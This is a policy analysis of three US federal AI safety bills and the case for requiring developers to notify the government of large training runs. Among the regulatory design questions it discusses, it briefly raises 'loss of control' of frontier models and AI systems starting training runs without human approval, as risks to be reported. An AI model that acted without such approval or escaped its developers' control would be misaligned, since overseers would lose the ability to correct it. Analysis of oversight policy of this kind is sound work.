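To restore the core of the 2023 order, a statute would have to require developers to notify the government when they decide to carry out a large training run. None of the three main AI safety bills in Congress in December 2026 appears to contain that requirement. The bills include much that the order did not, such as outside audits and the power to block dangerous models. Adding a notice requirement to any of them would take only a few lines.

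### The three bills

Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a revised version of her FRONTIER Act in November. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft.

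| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Who checks models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Emergency orders | Approval before every release | Federal standards, with power to block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
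| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and a Republican |

In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators published a framework under which developers would notify an oversight body before starting a large training run. A later bill, which did not pass, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud services.

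The three current bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats take control in January and can reintroduce them, but President Trump, who said in September that existing law was enough, could veto them.

### What FRONTIER would collect

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version of FRONTIER in July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in committee.

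The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), all these companies would have to publish a report when they release a model and tell a new under secretary of commerce about critical safety incidents.

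Larger companies would have more duties. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months would have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, join a public register and report catastrophic risks from its models, including models it uses only internally. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation", a private body with a government licence, and give that body access to unredacted records at any time.

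A company is covered only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework, the audit and the register, even though officials might know less about it than about any other company. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this by covering a company that meets either test, though its thresholds are higher.

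The register would show officials which companies to watch, but not what they were training. The framework could also come too late. Suppose Congress had passed the July text in early 2027, and a company with enough revenue and spending to be covered started its first run above 10^26 operations on 1 March 2028. A 56-day run would end on 26 April, but the company would have until 30 May to publish its plan for protecting the weights.

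FRONTIER's rules on reporting incidents are better than the state laws. California, New York and Illinois require a company to report stolen weights only if somebody is hurt, while FRONTIER's July text would require a report of the theft itself. It also covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone dies. But the wording is vague, because the text doesn't define "loss of control" and "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder. The reporting duty also applies only to models above 10^26 operations. If Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right that this threshold would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it under FRONTIER either.

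Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports that the revision turned the bill into a federal minimum that states can exceed.

### Licences and resident evaluators

MONITOR would go furthest towards licensing, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard. But the approval requirement would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff. MONITOR also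 apparently would not require developers to give notice of training runs, which critics of the 2024 rule feared would lead to licensing.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and a developer would be liable when its model took unintended actions against other people. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes incident reports and civil penalties.

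The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which computation is the most obvious. CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on computation without knowing about training runs, so SAFE would probably lead to some kind of notice even if no clause mentions it. Even without such notice, evaluators working at the company would learn of most runs.

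The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft would not until 18 months later. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators would start work in September 2028. The largest training runs would be about 11 times bigger by then if they kept growing fivefold a year, as they have in recent years.

### The argument over the bills

Preemption of state law has been the biggest source of trouble. FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of 269 pages according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would override some state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption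 would make it do more harm than good as written.

The July version narrowed the ban to cover only new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised its uniform standards in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and the Foundation for American Innovation thought the bill unusually promising. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favorable. By December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER, though Trahan says they are still talking.

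People also disagree about who should do the checking. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing private verifiers would adapt better. But companies that choose their own verifier may prefer a lenient one. The July bill is meant to prevent this through conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. It would also shield verifiers from most lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk (2026). SAFE's public evaluators would have less reason to please the company, but the government would have to compete with the companies they inspect to hire enough of them.

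NetChoice opposed the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules because they could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This objection is stronger against a verifier with access to everything than against a short notice containing a date and a number.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that the leaked text was much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

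### Reports on AI that builds AI

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to DiMolfetta, the aim was to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work while the White House task force decided how to deal with developers.

Officials who want warning of recursive self-improvement need to know how much of the development work AI agents did, and compute figures can't show this. Two companies could each give notice of a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, one where engineers designed the experiments and wrote the training code, and another where AI agents did nearly all of that work and people approved the result. The notices would be identical, but the second company might be ready for its next run in two months instead of eight, and its staff might understand much less about what they had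 built.

A House bill from August has a similar aim. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would give federal evaluators a better view of whether frontier models can do AI research on their own. What a model can do in a test may differ from what a company lets it do, so it helps to have information on both.

There is no agreed measure of AI's share of research, so a drafter would do better to ask companies for facts, such as whether an AI system started any training run without a person's approval, which decisions in the last run people made, and how much computation went to AI agents doing research. Asking for these facts is also safer under the First Amendment than asking for a company's opinion on how close its AI is to self-improvement.

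### Authority and threshold

Congress could settle most of the legal dispute over the 2023 order by enacting a sentence such as this: "A person who decides to carry out a covered training run shall notify the Under Secretary within seven days and before the run begins, whether or not the person intends to release the model." The duty to report would then not depend on whether quarterly reports are an industry study or whether national defence includes chatbots. The last clause would cover models that a company keeps to itself, which are a gap in the European Union's law.

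Congress could instead add the sentence to section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Commerce Department already runs surveys under that section, so it could start sooner. But a separate statute is safer because the duty would not depend on the DPA, which lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and is due to expire again on 11 December.

Explicit authority would also help officials enforce demands they are already making. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. If the task force has no better legal basis for this demand than for its October directive on incidents, it would find it hard to punish a company that refused. FRONTIER would put a similar demand into law.

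The statute itself would have to define a training run, because after Loper Bright judges might not accept the agency's definition. The simplest definition counts all the computation used to train one model, as the 2023 order did.

Choosing the threshold is harder. FRONTIER's July text requires the under secretary to consider better algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower the threshold, but permits only increases. Reviews are required only every two years, and a change would take at least another 180 days. Because the threshold couldn't be lowered, small companies would be certain that the law won't suddenly apply to them. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models really took fewer than 10^26 operations, officials would have no way to cover those models' successors.

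A threshold of 10^25 for the notice alone would work better, with a higher one for audits and testing. Epoch AI's highest forecast is about 80 publicly known models a year above 10^25 through 2028, many of them from outside the United States. A small office could read that many two-page notices. Officials should be able to raise or lower the threshold after public comment, within limits set by Congress. They would also need the power to apply the requirement to particular models below it, since no other trigger works early enough to replace compute. Companies would have less certainty about whether they are covered, but that matters little if they only have to file a short form.

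### Timing and contents

The seven-day period needs a clear starting point. It could start on the day a company approves the budget or reserves the chips, whichever comes first, which would answer Mozilla's question about when an idea becomes a plan. As with MIRI's one-week limit, officials would hear of late decisions before the run began. A developer that approved a run in January for the following autumn would file in January and might later cancel, so officials would receive some notices of runs that never happen. That seems better than learning in August of a run that ended in May.

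Some training runs exceed their planned size. A developer might plan 8 × 10^24 operations, like the results and continue. The statute should therefore also start the seven-day period when a company learns that a run already under way will cross the threshold.

The notice could include the estimated number of operations, the dates, the operator of the cluster, the people or companies that will hold the weights, and a phone number that someone answers at night. To cover the period before release, the developer would send two more messages of a line or two, one when the run ends and one when staff first use the model. Under this rule, officials would have heard of Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic's staff began using it.

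Officials could ask detailed questions about security and test results once or twice a year, as the trade groups wanted in 2024. In between, they would have to rely on older answers unless a notice gave them a reason to ask sooner.

A closed list of questions would address the state attorneys general's fear that officials might start asking about political content, but it would go out of date. Congress could let the agency add a question for one year in an emergency and require public comment before the question became permanent. An explicit ban on questions about a model's lawful opinions would have no downside, because the answers would not help anyone protect weights or stop a cyberattack.

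### Secrecy

The July FRONTIER text would exempt verifiers' reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk, and would have the agency set up a confidential channel for incident reports. A notice clause would need its own exemption, because even the date of a notice could help a rival.

Spying and political pressure are concerns as well as public-records law. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that one under secretary would receive the frameworks, audits and risk reports, including the unredacted versions, and that the commerce secretary could appoint that person without any particular process. Keeping the documents in one office would make them easier for a spy to steal, and a president could pressure a company through a single official. Requiring Senate confirmation and logging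 everyone who opens a report would help guard against that pressure. To reduce the risk from spying, the agency could leave the most sensitive documents at the company and delete the rest once it no longer needed them, as European law requires.

FRONTIER would also send reports to any state attorney general who opts in. That answers the complaint that the federal government might fail to act on a warning, and it gives states a reason to accept a federal system. But it could put copies in dozens of offices whose security varies widely. For notices of training runs, it would be enough to tell a state that a run is planned there and share the rest of the notice only if there is an incident.

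Secrecy makes it harder for the public to tell whether the system works. The agency could publish the number of notices it received each year and the number it followed up, without naming anyone. The Commerce Department did not publish these figures in 2024.

### Use of a report against its author

A company that reports a near miss gives evidence to anyone who wants to fine or sue it, which discourages reporting. FRONTIER would make this problem worse, because a state attorney general who opts in could both receive incident reports and sue for penalties. SAFE's liability rule would discourage reporting further, because the report might be the first proof that a model had done something its developer never intended.

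In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress generally barred governments from basing enforcement on information they learn only from a company's report, and kept the report itself out of court. The Act does not protect the underlying facts, so an investigator who finds the same evidence in the company's logs can use it. A similar clause for AI would encourage early and candid reports, and would protect companies much more firmly than a task force's advice that agencies be lenient.

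The protection would burden victims, because an injured person might need a long lawsuit to get information the government already had. The statute should therefore remove the protection if a report was late or knowingly false, and should let officials warn people whose systems a model has entered.

### Penalties, review and the states

The DPA's $10,000 fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer. FRONTIER's maximum of $1 million per violation per day may be too large for a missed form, since a notice 30 days late could cost $30 million, over a quarter of what it costs to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 operations. A large maximum is reasonable for a company that hides a run or lies about it. For an honest mistake, a warning and a modest daily fine would be enough, and staff would have less reason to conceal the mistake once they noticed it. The fine should also apply to small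 developers, unlike the fines in the state laws. Protecting employees who report a hidden run, and perhaps rewarding them, would probably deter more cheating than a higher maximum fine.

Representative Nancy Mace complained in 2024 that the reporting duty had no logical end. Congress could keep the duty in force permanently but let the detailed questions expire every three years unless the agency explained publicly how it had used the answers. This would be better than putting an expiry date on the whole statute, which would force Congress to look at the results, but Congress can easily miss a deadline even for a law with broad support, as it did with the DPA. FRONTIER already requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on private verifiers, and the office could also check whether anyone had read the notices.

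The dispute over state law matters less for training-run notices than for the bills as a whole, because no state requires such a notice. Congress could make the federal notice the only one a company must file and leave SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws unchanged. Companies would avoid filing the same form in several states, but New York's new office could not write its own notice rule. The office might reasonably object if the federal government then ignored the notices it received.
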